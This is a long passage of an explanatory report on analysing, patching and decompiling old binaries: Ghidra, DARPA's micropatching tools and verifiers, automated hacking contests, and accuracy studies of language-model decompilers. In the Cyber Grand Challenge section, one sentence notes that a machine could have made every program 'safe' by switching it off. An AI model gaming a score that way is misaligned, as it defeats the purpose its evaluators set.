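Even when the code is correct, a human reader can easily overlook a case. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers. For `check_speed`, the tool might call the speed *s*. At the jump it follows two paths, one where *s* ≤ 120 and one where *s* > 120, and records that the second sets the alarm. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of formulas. If the analyst asks for a speed that sets the alarm, the solver might return 121. If the analyst asks for a negative speed that sets it, the solver reports that none exists, because no number is both above 120 and below zero. This covers every negative speed without testing any of them. But forty independent conditions in a row produce 2^40 paths, over a trillion, and a loop can add more without end, so tools usually stop at some limit and leave the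 remaining paths unexplored.

Abstract interpretation avoids this explosion by keeping less information about each value. Reps's talk *Recovering Components from Executables*, on DARPA-funded work, illustrates this with an analysis that tracks only whether a number is negative, zero or positive. A negative number times a positive one is negative, so the analysis can follow signs through a program without the actual values. It always finishes, and it covers every possible input because it keeps all the possible signs whenever it can't rule any out. This can cause false alarms. The sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign or be zero, so the analysis may warn of a division by zero that can never happen. For `check_speed`, an analyst would track ranges instead of signs. If the speed always lies between 0 and 100, the analysis proves that this function never sets the alarm.

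Such a proof is reliable only if its model of the machine is accurate. Reps describes a program that finds the midpoint of two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Some analyses confirm that the midpoint always lies between the two, which is true in ordinary arithmetic. But a 32-bit processor that adds 1 to 2,147,483,647 gets −2,147,483,648, and half of that is far below both numbers.

### What no tool can do

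Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits all these methods. It shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a nontrivial question about behavior for every program. Whether a program behaves exactly like a given binary is such a question, so a perfect general checker for decompilers is also impossible.

However, the theorem does not rule out a tool that sometimes answers "unknown". Abstract interpretation can prove that some programs never divide by zero and issue a warning about the rest, and symbolic execution can find real failures without finding all of them. The theorem also does not rule out complete answers for a limited class of programs. `check_speed` has no loops and only two paths, so a tool can settle any question about what it does. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A tool could in principle search every state of a controller with 64 kilobytes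 of memory, but there are 2^524,288 of them.

*DeCompCert* decompiles only code that one compiler, CompCert, produced for 64-bit ARM processors. This narrow scope makes it possible to verify each result with a checker that its developers have proved correct. A result that passes behaves like the binary, although it may look nothing like the lost source. Few operators of old equipment will benefit directly, since hardly any of it runs code from CompCert.

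### Ghidra, the NSA's public tool

Leaked CIA documents revealed the existence of Ghidra, the NSA's decompilation tool, in 2017. The NSA released it at a security conference in March 2019 and published the source code a month later, according to Wikipedia's *Ghidra*. At the time, IDA Pro's disassembler cost $1,879, and the decompiler for each type of processor cost another $2,629, according to Botmonster Tech. Ghidra included a comparable decompiler for every processor it supports, free of charge.

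The NSA built Ghidra "to solve scaling and teaming problems" in complex reverse engineering, according to the tool's project page. Several analysts can work on one binary through a shared server. When one of them renames the function `FUN_00401200` to `check_speed`, colleagues can see the new name wherever another function calls it, so they do not have to work out its purpose again.

BSim, which the NSA added to Ghidra in 2023, searches for similar functions across many binaries. It summarizes each function as a list of numerical features derived from the decompiler's simplified P-code, then compares these lists. It can often match copies of a function built with different compilers because it does not compare their bytes. An operator that has found a flawed library function in one device can use BSim to look for it in the firmware of its other devices. A match shows only that two functions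 are similar, so an analyst still has to confirm that the flaw is present.

Ghidra's version 12.0, from December 2025, added abstract interpretation of P-code and an experimental symbolic execution tool, according to the change history of Ghidra (2025). Version 12.1 followed in May 2026, and the NSA had released 12.1.2 by July. In versions before 12.1, attackers with network access to a BSim database could read, change or delete its contents, according to *CVE-2026-52758* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

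There is no public count of Ghidra's users, but there is evidence that it is widely used. The developers of coreboot, free firmware that starts up computers, adopted it within months of its release, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory built CodeCut to work inside it. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a project that connects AI coding agents to Ghidra and similar tools and has over 200,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of this shows how many utilities or weapons programs use Ghidra.

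The NSA says it has used Ghidra to analyze malicious code and look for potential vulnerabilities in networks and systems. It has not published which binaries its analysts examined, how long the work took or how often they were wrong. The agency designed Ghidra to be extended, so it may well have private add-ons and BSim databases of unknown quality. In 2025 the NSA co-signed the call for large new investment in software understanding, which is some evidence that it has no secret general method for answering most mission questions. It could still be far ahead at finding single exploitable flaws.

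## Can old binaries be repaired without their source code?

In November 2017 Microsoft repaired a security flaw in Equation Editor, a program from 2000 that displays formulas in Office documents. The program copied a font name from the document into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the name would fit. A document with an overlong font name could overwrite neighboring memory and make the program run an attacker's code. A vendor would normally fix the source code and recompile it, but Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that someone had edited the binary by hand.

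When a compiler rebuilds a program, a function that has grown or shrunk usually shifts the functions after it. In the new Equation Editor, every function was still at its old address, although the code of five had changed. The engineer had also saved space to fit new code in. Each of the copying function's two callers needed an extra five-byte instruction to pass it the amount of space available. In one caller, the engineer freed the bytes by keeping a value in a register instead of in memory. In two other functions, the engineer added six length checks, one of which blocks the published attack. To make room for them, the engineer replaced a routine that copies four bytes at a time with a shorter one that copies single bytes.

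Kolsek could only speculate about why Microsoft did not rebuild the program. The company may have lost the source code, or it may have wanted to avoid retesting a rebuilt version. The engineer changed five functions in a file of more than 500 kilobytes and could leave the rest unchanged.

### What a rebuild changes

Even a vendor with the source code may have reason to avoid rebuilding the software. According to *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), a small change to the code can produce a binary that differs in many places, which makes testing harder.

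In late 2024, three manufacturers recalled trucks with a Bendix brake controller because noise on the power line that also carries data from the trailer could corrupt the controller's memory and take it offline. The recall covered an estimated 450,000 units. Bendix supplied new firmware. In *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, Gardiner (2026) compared it with the old version and found differences throughout the program. The change to the source may have been small, but it could not be identified from the bytes alone.

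Gardiner reconstructed parts of the firmware and found that the update had removed functions that handled messages from the trailer line. Attackers can inject signals into that line wirelessly, and flaws in some of these functions could have let them run code on the brake controller. The safety recall had therefore also closed undocumented security holes, and a trucking company that installed the update had no practical way to find this out.

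### DARPA's Assured Micropatching program

In October 2019 DARPA announced Assured Micropatching (AMP), a program to make repairs like the one to Equation Editor faster and safer. A micropatch repairs a binary by changing as few bytes as possible. According to DARPA's *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019), important software often stayed vulnerable for months or years, even when engineers knew how to correct the flaw in the source code. They still had to find the corresponding place in the binary, write the patch by hand and test the result, with little assurance that everything else would still work.

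Bratus, who ran AMP, compares the usual way of updating software to tearing down a house to remodel one room. AMP was meant to replace the decompiler and the compiler, the two tools that make updates work this way.

An ordinary decompiler tries to produce readable code, but a known repair may not fit that code. Suppose a pump controller contains a free software library with a flaw, and the library's developers have published a three-line fix. The decompiled function may do the same thing as the library's source but arrange a loop differently and split one variable into two, so the three lines have no obvious place. Goal-driven decompilation uses whatever is known about the original, such as samples of its source code or its build process, to search for an equivalent version that the fix does fit. A "recompiler" then translates only the change and preserves as much of the existing binary as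 possible.

### Finding the place to repair

An engineer who knows which library is flawed still has to find it in the firmware. CodeCut, the Johns Hopkins tool, helps narrow the search by estimating where the code from one source file ends and the next begins. Linkers usually place the functions from one file next to each other, and these functions tend to call one another. If functions 1 to 40 mostly call each other, and so do functions 41 to 90, the boundary probably lies between 40 and 41. The developers hoped to "unlink" firmware into modules like these so that an engineer could decompile one, repair it and link it back in. According to Bratus, as of August 2021 they had improved the estimates with a neural network but were still working towards decompiling whole modules.

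Engineers often have source code that nearly matches the binary, such as another version of the same library. Binary Structure Inference (BSI), a tool from the US company STR, tries to pair each function in the binary with one in the source. It compares the text and constants the functions contain, the parameters they take and the functions they call. If a function in the binary contains the same error message as one in the source, and both call three functions that also match, the two are probably the same. Because the exact version and compiler settings are often unknown, BSI searches a range of both. It can then show which part of the binary a correction to the source would affect.

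### Writing and inserting the patch

Aarno Labs, another contractor, built a tool called MRAM that lets engineers edit C-like code instead of machine instructions. The tool converts the binary into this code, the engineer changes a condition or adds a line, and the tool translates the edit into a small change to the binary. For example, an engineer could add a check that a vehicle's speed is above zero without choosing a register for the speed.

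A patch to a binary must not overwrite a register that the surrounding code is about to use, and it has to fit into the available space. If there is no room, the patch can replace an instruction with a jump to unused memory, where the new code runs before jumping back. The US research company Draper and Carnegie Mellon University built a tool called VIBES that treats these requirements as constraints and uses a solver to find instructions that satisfy them. VIBES also proves that it made only the intended change, according to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*. The proof covers only the insertion of the patch, so it doesn't show that the engineer intended the right change.

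### Comparing the old and new binaries

An engineer can find out what a patch does by comparing the program's behavior before and after the patch. PATE, a verifier from Galois, takes two binaries and determines under what conditions they behave differently. It needs no written specification because the old binary serves as one.

A small patch from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VERIBIN*, is suitable for working through this method. A function stores a value in a table with 1,024 places, numbered 0 to 1,023:

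```c
int data[1024];

int foo(int a, int b)
{
    if (a >= 1024)      /* patched: if (a >= 1024 || a < 0) */
        return -1;      /* error */
    data[a] = bar(b);
    return 0;           /* success */
}
```

The old version rejects positions that are too high but accepts negative ones. If `a` is −1, it writes to the four bytes before the table, which may hold other data. The patch adds the missing check with two machine instructions, a comparison and a jump.

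The verifier assumes that both versions start with the same memory and the same inputs, but leaves `a` and `b` as symbols. The old version has two paths, one for `a` ≥ 1024 and one for all other values. The patched version has three, because it also separates negative values from valid positions. The verifier pairs each old path with each new one and asks a solver whether any input could follow both. No number is both at least 1,024 and below zero, for example, so it discards that pair. Three pairs remain:

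| Value of `a` | Old binary | Patched binary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 or more | Returns −1 | Returns −1 |
| 0 to 1,023 | Stores `bar(b)` in the table, returns 0 | Stores `bar(b)` in the table, returns 0 |
| Below 0 | Calls `bar(b)`, writes outside the table, returns 0 | Returns −1 |

For each pair, the verifier compares the effects that could influence the rest of the program, such as the returned value, the memory written and the functions called. Only the last row differs, so the result is the condition `a < 0`. This condition covers all roughly 18 billion billion combinations of two 32-bit inputs, and an engineer who cannot read machine code can understand it.

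The engineer then has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. In this case it probably is, but some other part of the program may pass a negative position and fail to handle the error it now receives. The patched version also skips the call to `bar`, which matters if `bar` also does something useful, such as resetting a timer. The patch runs slightly slower too, and comparing results does not show whether the delay is too long for an engine controller.

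This kind of comparison can also expose a patch that does too much. *cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison tool that Draper built under AMP and a test of it on a small database program. The program joins a command, a user's role and some data into one text, separated by semicolons. A guest may not delete data, but a guest who enters the command "DELETE;root" can make the program read "root" as the role. The first patch rejects any text with more than two semicolons. The tool showed that this stops the attack, but it also produced an example of a legitimate request that the patch would reject because the data to be stored contained a semicolon. A second patch, which checks only the command for semicolons, did not have this problem.

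Wu and colleagues at Purdue University built a verifier called VeriBin. It classifies a patch as safe if the new version accepts no inputs that the old one rejected and gives the same results for all inputs it still accepts. This means only that the program's normal functions still work; the flaw may remain. On 86 pairs of binaries, VeriBin classified 93.0% correctly, in about 22 minutes on average, and never classified an unsafe patch as safe. An analyst sometimes had to help, for instance by confirming that two functions do the same job.

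Verifiers of this kind can do so much because the two binaries are mostly identical. For the same reason, they can't answer most mission questions. For example, if both versions contain the same remote kill switch, the comparison won't reveal it.

### How DARPA tested the tools

DARPA chose heavy trucks as its test case because they depend on a lot of embedded firmware. The tests had three phases, according to Bratus. The teams started with programs of 1,000 to 10,000 lines of source code on development boards, then moved to a vehicle's electronic control module with about 500,000 lines, and finally to a networked truck system with about 5 million. Colorado State University built a testbed for this purpose that included the Cummins CM2350, a control module for truck engines. Purdue's team also demonstrated its patching tool on drone firmware.

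The most specific result comes from Aarno Labs, which reported in August 2021 that its average patch changed only four instructions. In one DARPA challenge, its analysis showed that a patch had changed 1 function and left 20 unchanged. These are the contractor's own figures, from before the program's later challenges, and a four-instruction patch can still be wrong.

DARPA's best-known claim concerns the time needed to test and deploy a patched system, which it hoped in 2019 to cut from "months and years to just days". Its closing summary, DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program*, presents a reduction from months to days as achieved but gives no measured times or examples. Draper writes only that the time "should be reduced". Much of that time goes into recertification, in which evaluators read through piles of documents, so the time also depends on whether they accept a proof in place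 of some of the tests.

DARPA lists Cummins, the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and two NASA centers among AMP's partners, but it doesn't list any truck, satellite or weapon in service that received a micropatch. Several of the program's tools are free for anyone to use. In February 2025, DARPA officials were urging Pentagon managers to adopt the agency's security tools. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some of these tools had reached military programs but that adoption was limited. The best evidence that a hand-edited binary can work in the field is still Equation Editor, which Microsoft repaired before AMP existed.

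### Repairing decompiled functions automatically

Reiter and colleagues, whose universities also had teams in AMP, have measured how well repairs to decompiled code work. Their experiment showed that single functions are much easier to recompile than whole programs, so they built a system that repairs programs automatically by decompiling only the functions most likely to contain the fault, typically fewer than 20. To find these functions, the system runs the program on inputs that work and on one that makes it fail, and notes which functions are active in each case. Existing repair tools then try many small edits to the decompiled code and keep one that passes all the tests. The system compiles the edited functions, adds them to the binary and redirects calls from the old versions to the new ones.

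One of the test programs, a casino-style card game, increased a counter before checking whether it had reached its limit, so the counter could overflow. The repair tools moved the increase after the check, as the program's developers had done in their own fix.

The system mitigated 85 of 148 defects in programs from a 2016 DARPA hacking contest, including 20 that the contest's winning system had not patched. Depending on the repair method, it succeeded in 51 to 69 cases, compared with 32 to 57 for the same tools working on the original source. This comparison somewhat favors the decompiled code, because the tools failed to start on 20 to 78 of the original programs. Still, the results suggest that the lack of source code was not the main obstacle to repair.

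"Mitigated" means a patched program passed the tests and resisted a known attack. One patch met this standard by making the program report an error partway through the attack, but left the underlying flaw in place. Such patches were about as common when the tools had the original source as when they didn't have it. An operator under attack might still accept such a patch for a few days.

A newer system, *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026), deals with errors that appear only when the repaired function runs. For example, a decompiler may treat the parts of one record as separate variables. The code looks right, but a compiler may place these variables in a different order in memory, and other functions that expect the record will read the wrong values. SCRIBE takes the original layout from the binary and forces the compiler to keep it. This and similar corrections raised the share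 of functions that passed all tests after decompilation with Hex-Rays from 66.2% to 80.7%.

With SCRIBE, the researchers patched 13 of 14 real vulnerabilities in two collections of widely used Linux tools. They also asked 18 people to repair three of these vulnerabilities both with and without it. All 54 attempts with SCRIBE succeeded, in an average of 7 minutes, but only 2 of the 54 without it did. The participants received the decompiled code of the vulnerable function and the official source fix, so they only had to transfer a known repair to a binary, which is the problem AMP started from.

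### Larger changes to old software

Some operators want to replace an entire component or move software to new hardware. DARPA has funded several programs for this purpose, and they vary in what they need to start with.

Georgia Tech's "distillation" project converts a binary's machine code into a graph with readable code attached, which engineers can edit in C or C++ and turn back into a working program. The $10 million project aimed to update old military software in weeks or months instead of years, according to Georgia Tech's *‘Distilling’ Outdated Software Could Save Defense Dept. Millions in Time and Money* (2023). Brendan Saltaformaggio, one of the project's leaders, said that the prototype had handled every challenge DARPA had set, as quoted in Slashdot's *Why DARPA Hopes To 'Distill' Old Binaries Into Readable Code*. This is the team's own assessment, given without a list of the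 challenges or an error rate.

ReMath, short for Recovery of Symbolic Mathematics from Code, aimed to recover equations from control software. A speed controller might set the throttle to 2 × (target speed − actual speed) plus 0.1 × the sum of all earlier differences. In the binary, this formula becomes a series of multiplications and additions, mixed with steps that convert units and limit the result. A control engineer who cannot read machine code could see from the recovered formula that a factor is ten times too large. The equation would not explain the rest of the program, such as how it handles network commands.

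V-SPELLS starts from old source code, so it does not help an operator that has only a binary. DARPA said at the launch that the program responded to owners' fear that a new component, even one proved correct, would not fit the system around it. DARPA now lists the program as complete. Galois' *V-SPELLS* describes three tools that the company delivered. With an expert's guidance, Taphos maps the parts of a C program and their connections. Walrus turns selected parts into higher-level models that engineers can modify. Oxide then generates new C code from a model and checks at every step that the code cannot access the wrong memory. The company gives no figures on how well the tools work on real military software.

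TRACTOR, which started in June 2025, aims to translate C automatically into Rust, a language designed to prevent such memory errors. Wallach, who runs the program, says in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical software involve these errors. Six teams have tried their methods on small test programs, but Wallach considered it too early to name a winner.

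Wallach thinks that proving a translation equivalent is harder than producing it. Wallach gives the example of a C program that prints "Hello" and a name supplied by the user, and that may crash if there is no name. One existing tool translates it into Rust that can crash in the same way. A programmer's version prints the greeting without a name, which makes it better software but not faithful to the original. If an old program has no specification, its translators have to decide throughout the code whether to keep the original behavior, while the writers of a micropatch have to decide this only where they change something.

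### Building new software from proofs

DARPA's HACMS program avoided the problem of old binaries by building critical software from scratch. From 2012 to 2016, its contractors used formal methods before and during construction to prove mathematically that the software had certain properties. They demonstrated the results on a small quadcopter and, in 2017, on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter. A team of hackers tried and failed to break into the helicopter, according to Albon, who cites an engineer at Collins Aerospace, a company whose predecessor worked on the program.

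A failed attack by one team does not prove that nobody could succeed, but it is stronger evidence than AMP has for any system in service. A verifier like PATE compares two binaries to show that a patch preserves the old behavior, whatever that was, while a HACMS-style proof shows that the new software meets a written requirement. To get such a proof, the owner has to write down what the software should do and build it to match. An operator with a forty-year-old controller and no documents would first have to recover the requirements, which would take the kind of understanding that a micropatch does not require.

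### How much an engineer has to understand

An engineer can safely repair one part of a program without understanding all of it. The engineer has to know what the faulty function does, what its callers depend on and which inputs make the new version behave differently. Beyond that, the engineer only has to show that the patch leaves the rest of the program's behavior unchanged. For example, the engineer who shortened a copying routine in Equation Editor did not have to know how the program draws a square root.

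Repairing a program teaches its owner little about the parts nobody examined. By January 2018, another exploitable flaw had been found in the updated Equation Editor. Kolsek (2018) closed it with a micropatch that used the same logic as Microsoft's length checks. Microsoft gave up on repairing the program and deleted it in a later Office update (0patch, *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life*).

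## How much of the reverse engineer's work can machines now do?

The card game that Reiter and colleagues repaired came from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines had to find and fix flaws in binaries without human help. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Brumley (2018) recalls that DARPA wanted the contest to do for security what an earlier one had done for driverless cars.

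DARPA had the programs written for the contest, so nobody had analyzed them before, and the machines received them without source code. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the final lasted nearly twelve hours. Teams scored points for protecting their own computers, finding flaws and keeping the software working. The last criterion was needed because a machine could otherwise have made every program safe by switching it off.

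DARPA also built a simplified operating system for the contest. It had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. Programs use these calls to request services such as reading from a network connection. An analysis tool must model what each call can do to the program's data, so methods such as symbolic execution were much easier to apply in the contest than on an ordinary computer.

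Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the contest's $2 million first prize even though it did nothing for most of the last part, TechBeacon reported. It then became the first machine invited to the DEF CON conference's hacking tournament for human teams (DARPA, 2016), where it finished last. DARPA's page on the program mentions major military platforms among the systems that need automated protection, but it doesn't name any that Mayhem later examined.

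### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. By then the teams could use large language models. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source C and Java projects, so they knew how many flaws there were to find.

The seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports give lower percentages because DARPA first put the total at 70. The finalists submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

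The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and 6 in C. CyberScoop reported that they produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. Their success rate on unplanted flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contained.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task is one successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a patch for it. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. That comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, although the teams often duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes the cost of showing that a program has no flaws left.

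DARPA (2025) described the goal as software that finds and patches vulnerabilities "in source code". The entrants could read names and comments, and rebuild each program with extra checks that report memory errors. An operator with only a binary can do neither. The 2016 contest used binaries, but they were small artificial programs on an artificial operating system. So neither contest tested machines on the binary of a real product.

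### How a language model decompiles

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from existing text. To train one to decompile, researchers compile a large amount of open-source code, then train the model to produce the original source code from the resulting machine code. Other models rewrite the output of an ordinary decompiler such as Ghidra.

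*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods and found that those starting from decompiler output did better. One likely reason is that Ghidra's output looks much the same for every processor, while machine code does not. General-purpose models did about as well as models specially trained to rewrite decompiler output.

A language model can suggest replacements for the names that compilation removed. Given the decompiled function `FUN_00401200`, which compares a number with 120 and sets another number to 1, a model might suggest `check_speed`. But `check_temperature` would be just as plausible, because nothing in the function's 13 bytes favors either name. The surrounding code may help, for instance if a caller reads the number from a wheel sensor. PurCL, a research group at Purdue University, has built tools that use language models to recover variable names and types,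 as part of DARPA's V-SPELLS program.

A function's instructions do not always determine what it computes. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol on a function that subtracts 1.5 from one number and adds 1.5 to another. The compiler had stored the 1.5 in a separate part of the binary, and the model, which saw only the function's instructions, wrote 1.0 instead. When it was also given the stored data, it wrote 1.5. A real binary contains this data, so an operator should give the model the whole file rather than isolated functions.

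Newer systems also let the model revise its work. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fills a list with numbers, each 2 higher than the last. For the input 3 it should return 3, 5, 7. The model's first version was easy to read and compiled without errors, but it returned 3, 7, 9. After the system reported the failed test, the model corrected the formula.

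### Three ways to measure the result

The weakest measure is the recompilation rate, the share of decompiled functions that a compiler accepts. Kohli and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the function must also match the code that calls it in the number and types of inputs. A function can compile on its own and still take two inputs where the rest of the program supplies three.

The re-execution rate is the share of functions that also give the right outputs in a set of tests. The strictest measure is the byte-match rate, the share of functions whose recompiled machine code matches the original byte for byte. Researchers recompile with the original compiler and settings, and ignore addresses that depend on where the code is placed. Identical machine code does the same thing for every input, including untested ones. However, a correct function can fail this comparison because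 the compiler chose a different register.

In 2024, researchers at a US national laboratory got correct results only for very short sequences of code, as Márquez, Stavenger and Fujimoto (2024) reported in *Assurance of Reasoning Enabled Systems (ARES)*. A year later, *SK2Decompile* (2025) presented a pair of specialized models that passed the tests for about 70% of the functions in one collection of short exercises and 60% in another. The best results from 2026 come from larger models working on functions from real projects:

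| Source | Model and processors | Compiles and fits its caller | Passes tests | Matches bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | Open-weight model with repeated feedback, nine types of processor | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| Ashok and colleagues | GPT 6 Sol, one attempt, 64-bit PC processors | 89.8% | 84.1% | Not measured |

On three other types of processor, GPT 6 Sol passed the tests for 75 to 79% of functions. It had one attempt at each function and no feedback, so it would probably do better if it could revise its answers.

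These scores are for single functions, and as with ordinary decompilers, far fewer whole programs would be entirely correct. The scores also depend heavily on the test functions. The models from *SK2Decompile* passed only 33% in the comparison by Kohli and colleagues, which included processors those models were not trained for. Both 2026 studies used functions from a public collection that predates the models Kohli and colleagues tested, and both studies warn that the models may have seen some of the answers in training. A model would not have that advantage with an operator's unpublished firmware.

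Two findings from Kohli and colleagues are particularly relevant to old equipment. On the small ARM processors common in embedded devices, the best method they tried passed the tests for only 41% of functions. They also tried binaries compiled from languages other than C, including Ada, which the Pentagon commissioned for its embedded systems. An open-weight model, allowed to revise its code once, passed the tests for 59% of the C functions. For Ada binaries, it passed for 13% when it wrote C and 1% when it tried to write Ada. This test used only 50 functions per language, and an AI had translated the Ada functions from C, so they may not resemble real Ada programs.

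### Code that reads well and does something else

When Ghidra cannot work out a type, it writes a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which shows the analyst that something is missing. A language model tends to fill the gap with something plausible. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, call the results "confident inventions".

One study used 291 functions from real code libraries to test whether decompiled code still behaves like the original after a language model rewrites it. It compared the two versions of each function on many generated inputs rather than a few fixed tests. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of the functions and behaved like the original on every input for 74%. After LLM4Decompile, a specialized model from 2024, rewrote this output, 90% compiled but only 62% behaved like the original. The drop was smaller when GLM-5.2,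 a newer general-purpose model, rewrote the output of the Hex-Rays decompiler, with the share of matching functions falling from 78% to 71%.

Ordinary tests miss some of these errors. Across three established test collections, 4.9% of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently from the original on other inputs. One function converts a position number into coordinates on a grid divided into bands of six columns, though the last band can have a different width. Its ten tests used only small numbers and never reached the last band. One model's version got the last band wrong and another's gave wrong results for very large numbers, but both passed all ten tests.

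Such errors are most dangerous when an analyst is looking for flaws. The researchers also decompiled 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. In 25 cases, LLM4Decompile's rewritten version did not crash on an input that crashes the original. An analyst who tested only that version would have missed a flaw that was still in the binary the operator was running. No flaw disappeared this way in Ghidra's own output, although that output compiled for far fewer of the functions.

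### Games rebuilt from their binaries

Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of video games to run them on new machines, modify them or preserve them. Many aim for "matching decompilation", in which the new source must compile to exactly the bytes of the original game. This used to take several active contributors years, even for a game of moderate size.

On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked the progress of decompilation projects, announced that it would close. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that AI had broken the community side of decompilation, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Encounter said that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could greatly speed up the work "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but that some people were using AI to finish other people's projects without contributing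 to them, or to rush out game versions that barely worked. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site opened in 2024 and is closing its public index of projects. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reported in November that some decompilation communities had given up altogether.

Encounter gave no figures for how many games AI has completed or how much human help it needed. But Encounter ran a site for tracking such projects, and so was well placed to notice the change and had little reason to exaggerate it.

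This work suits AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) because a program can check every attempt. Suppose an agent trying to reproduce the 13 bytes of `check_speed` writes `speed >= 120` instead of `speed > 120`. A typical compiler turns this into a comparison with 119, so the third byte becomes 77 instead of 78. If the agent treats the speed as a number that cannot be negative, the compiler uses a different jump instruction, and the fourth byte changes from 7E to 76. Either way, the agent can see where the bytes differ and try again, thousands of times if necessary, without asking a person. Agents can also work on a game's many functions in parallel.

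If the new source compiles to all the original bytes, the analyst can also search it for a kill switch without worrying that an incorrectly decompiled function hides one. But the comparison doesn't check names or comments, so the 13 bytes would still match if the agent had named the function `check_temperature`.

### When an operator's firmware offers no such check

An operator always has the original binary but may not have the compiler that produced it. A different compiler or different settings will usually produce different bytes even from correct source code, so a mismatch no longer shows that the agent made a mistake. The operator can try to identify the compiler from patterns in the binary, but may be unable to get a copy if the compiler is forty years old.

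When a byte comparison isn't possible, the agent can run both programs and compare what they do. Hobbyists can run a console game in an emulator, but firmware for a pump controller needs signals from sensors and valves, often with precise timing, and there may be no simulator for the circuit board. The method does work for firmware when a simulator is available. Kohli and colleagues describe a system in which an AI agent decompiles programs for AVR chips, a family of small controllers, then recompiles the code with a freely available compiler and compares its behavior with the original's in a simulator that is accurate to a single clock cycle.

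Checking a program by running it also requires good tests. Wallach, who runs DARPA's TRACTOR program, points out that old software often lacks them, and the people who know which rare conditions matter may have retired. A verifier like PATE could cover all inputs without tests, but it works well because the patched binary it compares with the old one is almost identical. A program rebuilt with a different compiler may differ in every function.

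An operator should therefore find out whether it can get the compiler and a working simulator before paying for an AI decompilation. If it can get neither, the source code it receives may be very readable, but nobody will be able to check it automatically.

### Cheaper reading and faster writing

AI could reduce the software understanding gap by making it faster to read code. Human experts may need a year for an assessment, but agents can work in parallel and repeat the assessment whenever the vendor releases an update. PurCL reports that its AI agents have found over 300 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects. However, the operator with the one-week deadline wanted to know that its software had no flaws, and faster searching provides only limited evidence of that.

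AI could also widen the gap, because it both reads and writes code. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written copies of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office appeared within a few days in October 2026. He doesn't say whether anyone reviewed their code, and people would struggle to read programs this large as quickly as AI writes them.

AI-written software can be opaque in a new way, because it may come with complete, well-commented source code that no person has ever read. The programmers who wrote an old binary's source code at least understood it at the time. An operator that secures the rights to AI-written code can study it, but there may be no programmer who can explain why, for example, a limit is set to 120.

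AI will probably help people understand more of the old binaries they run, because the program in a forty-year-old controller stays the same length while the models improve. How well people understand new software will depend on whether review keeps up with production, which none of the research described here measures. Review may fall behind because a developer can stop when the program does what the customer wants, while a reviewer also has to consider everything else it might do. Vendors also still earn more from shipping products than from making them easy to examine. But the same models can write tests and proofs along with the code, if customers insist on them.

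### Does an operator understand a program that an AI has explained?

Under Sandia's definition, a tool's answer must be correct and people must be able to follow it. Research on AI decompilation has rarely tested whether they can. Kohli and colleagues reviewed 22 papers and found only four user studies, which differed in their participants, questions and rating scales.

In their own comparison, the method that passed the most tests produced code that scored only slightly higher than Ghidra's on an automatic measure of readability. Methods that produced much more readable code failed more tests. An operator who chooses the most readable version may therefore be choosing a less accurate one.

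The SCRIBE experiment showed that better tools can help people repair a binary, but participants could transfer a known fix without being able to say what else the program does. A better test of understanding would be to ask people to predict what the program will do with an input they have not seen, then run the program on it to check.

Suppose an AI tells an operator that `check_speed` sets off an alarm above 120 kilometers per hour. The operator can ask which instructions support this and find the comparison with 120 in the binary. The comparison doesn't include a unit, so the AI must have inferred it from other code or guessed it. An operator who notices this knows to check the sensor's documentation before relying on the alarm. Accepting the whole claim unchecked means trusting the AI much as a customer trusts a vendor's attestation.

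## What do operators not know about the AI models they inherit?

An operator that uses an AI model to explain old firmware also depends on that model, and may know even less about it than about the firmware. The model is an inherited model, meaning a neural network that the operator uses or adapts but did not train from scratch. Few operators have the computing power and expertise to train a large model, so they buy access to one or download one, sometimes after several other organizations have changed it.

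### From the developer to the operator

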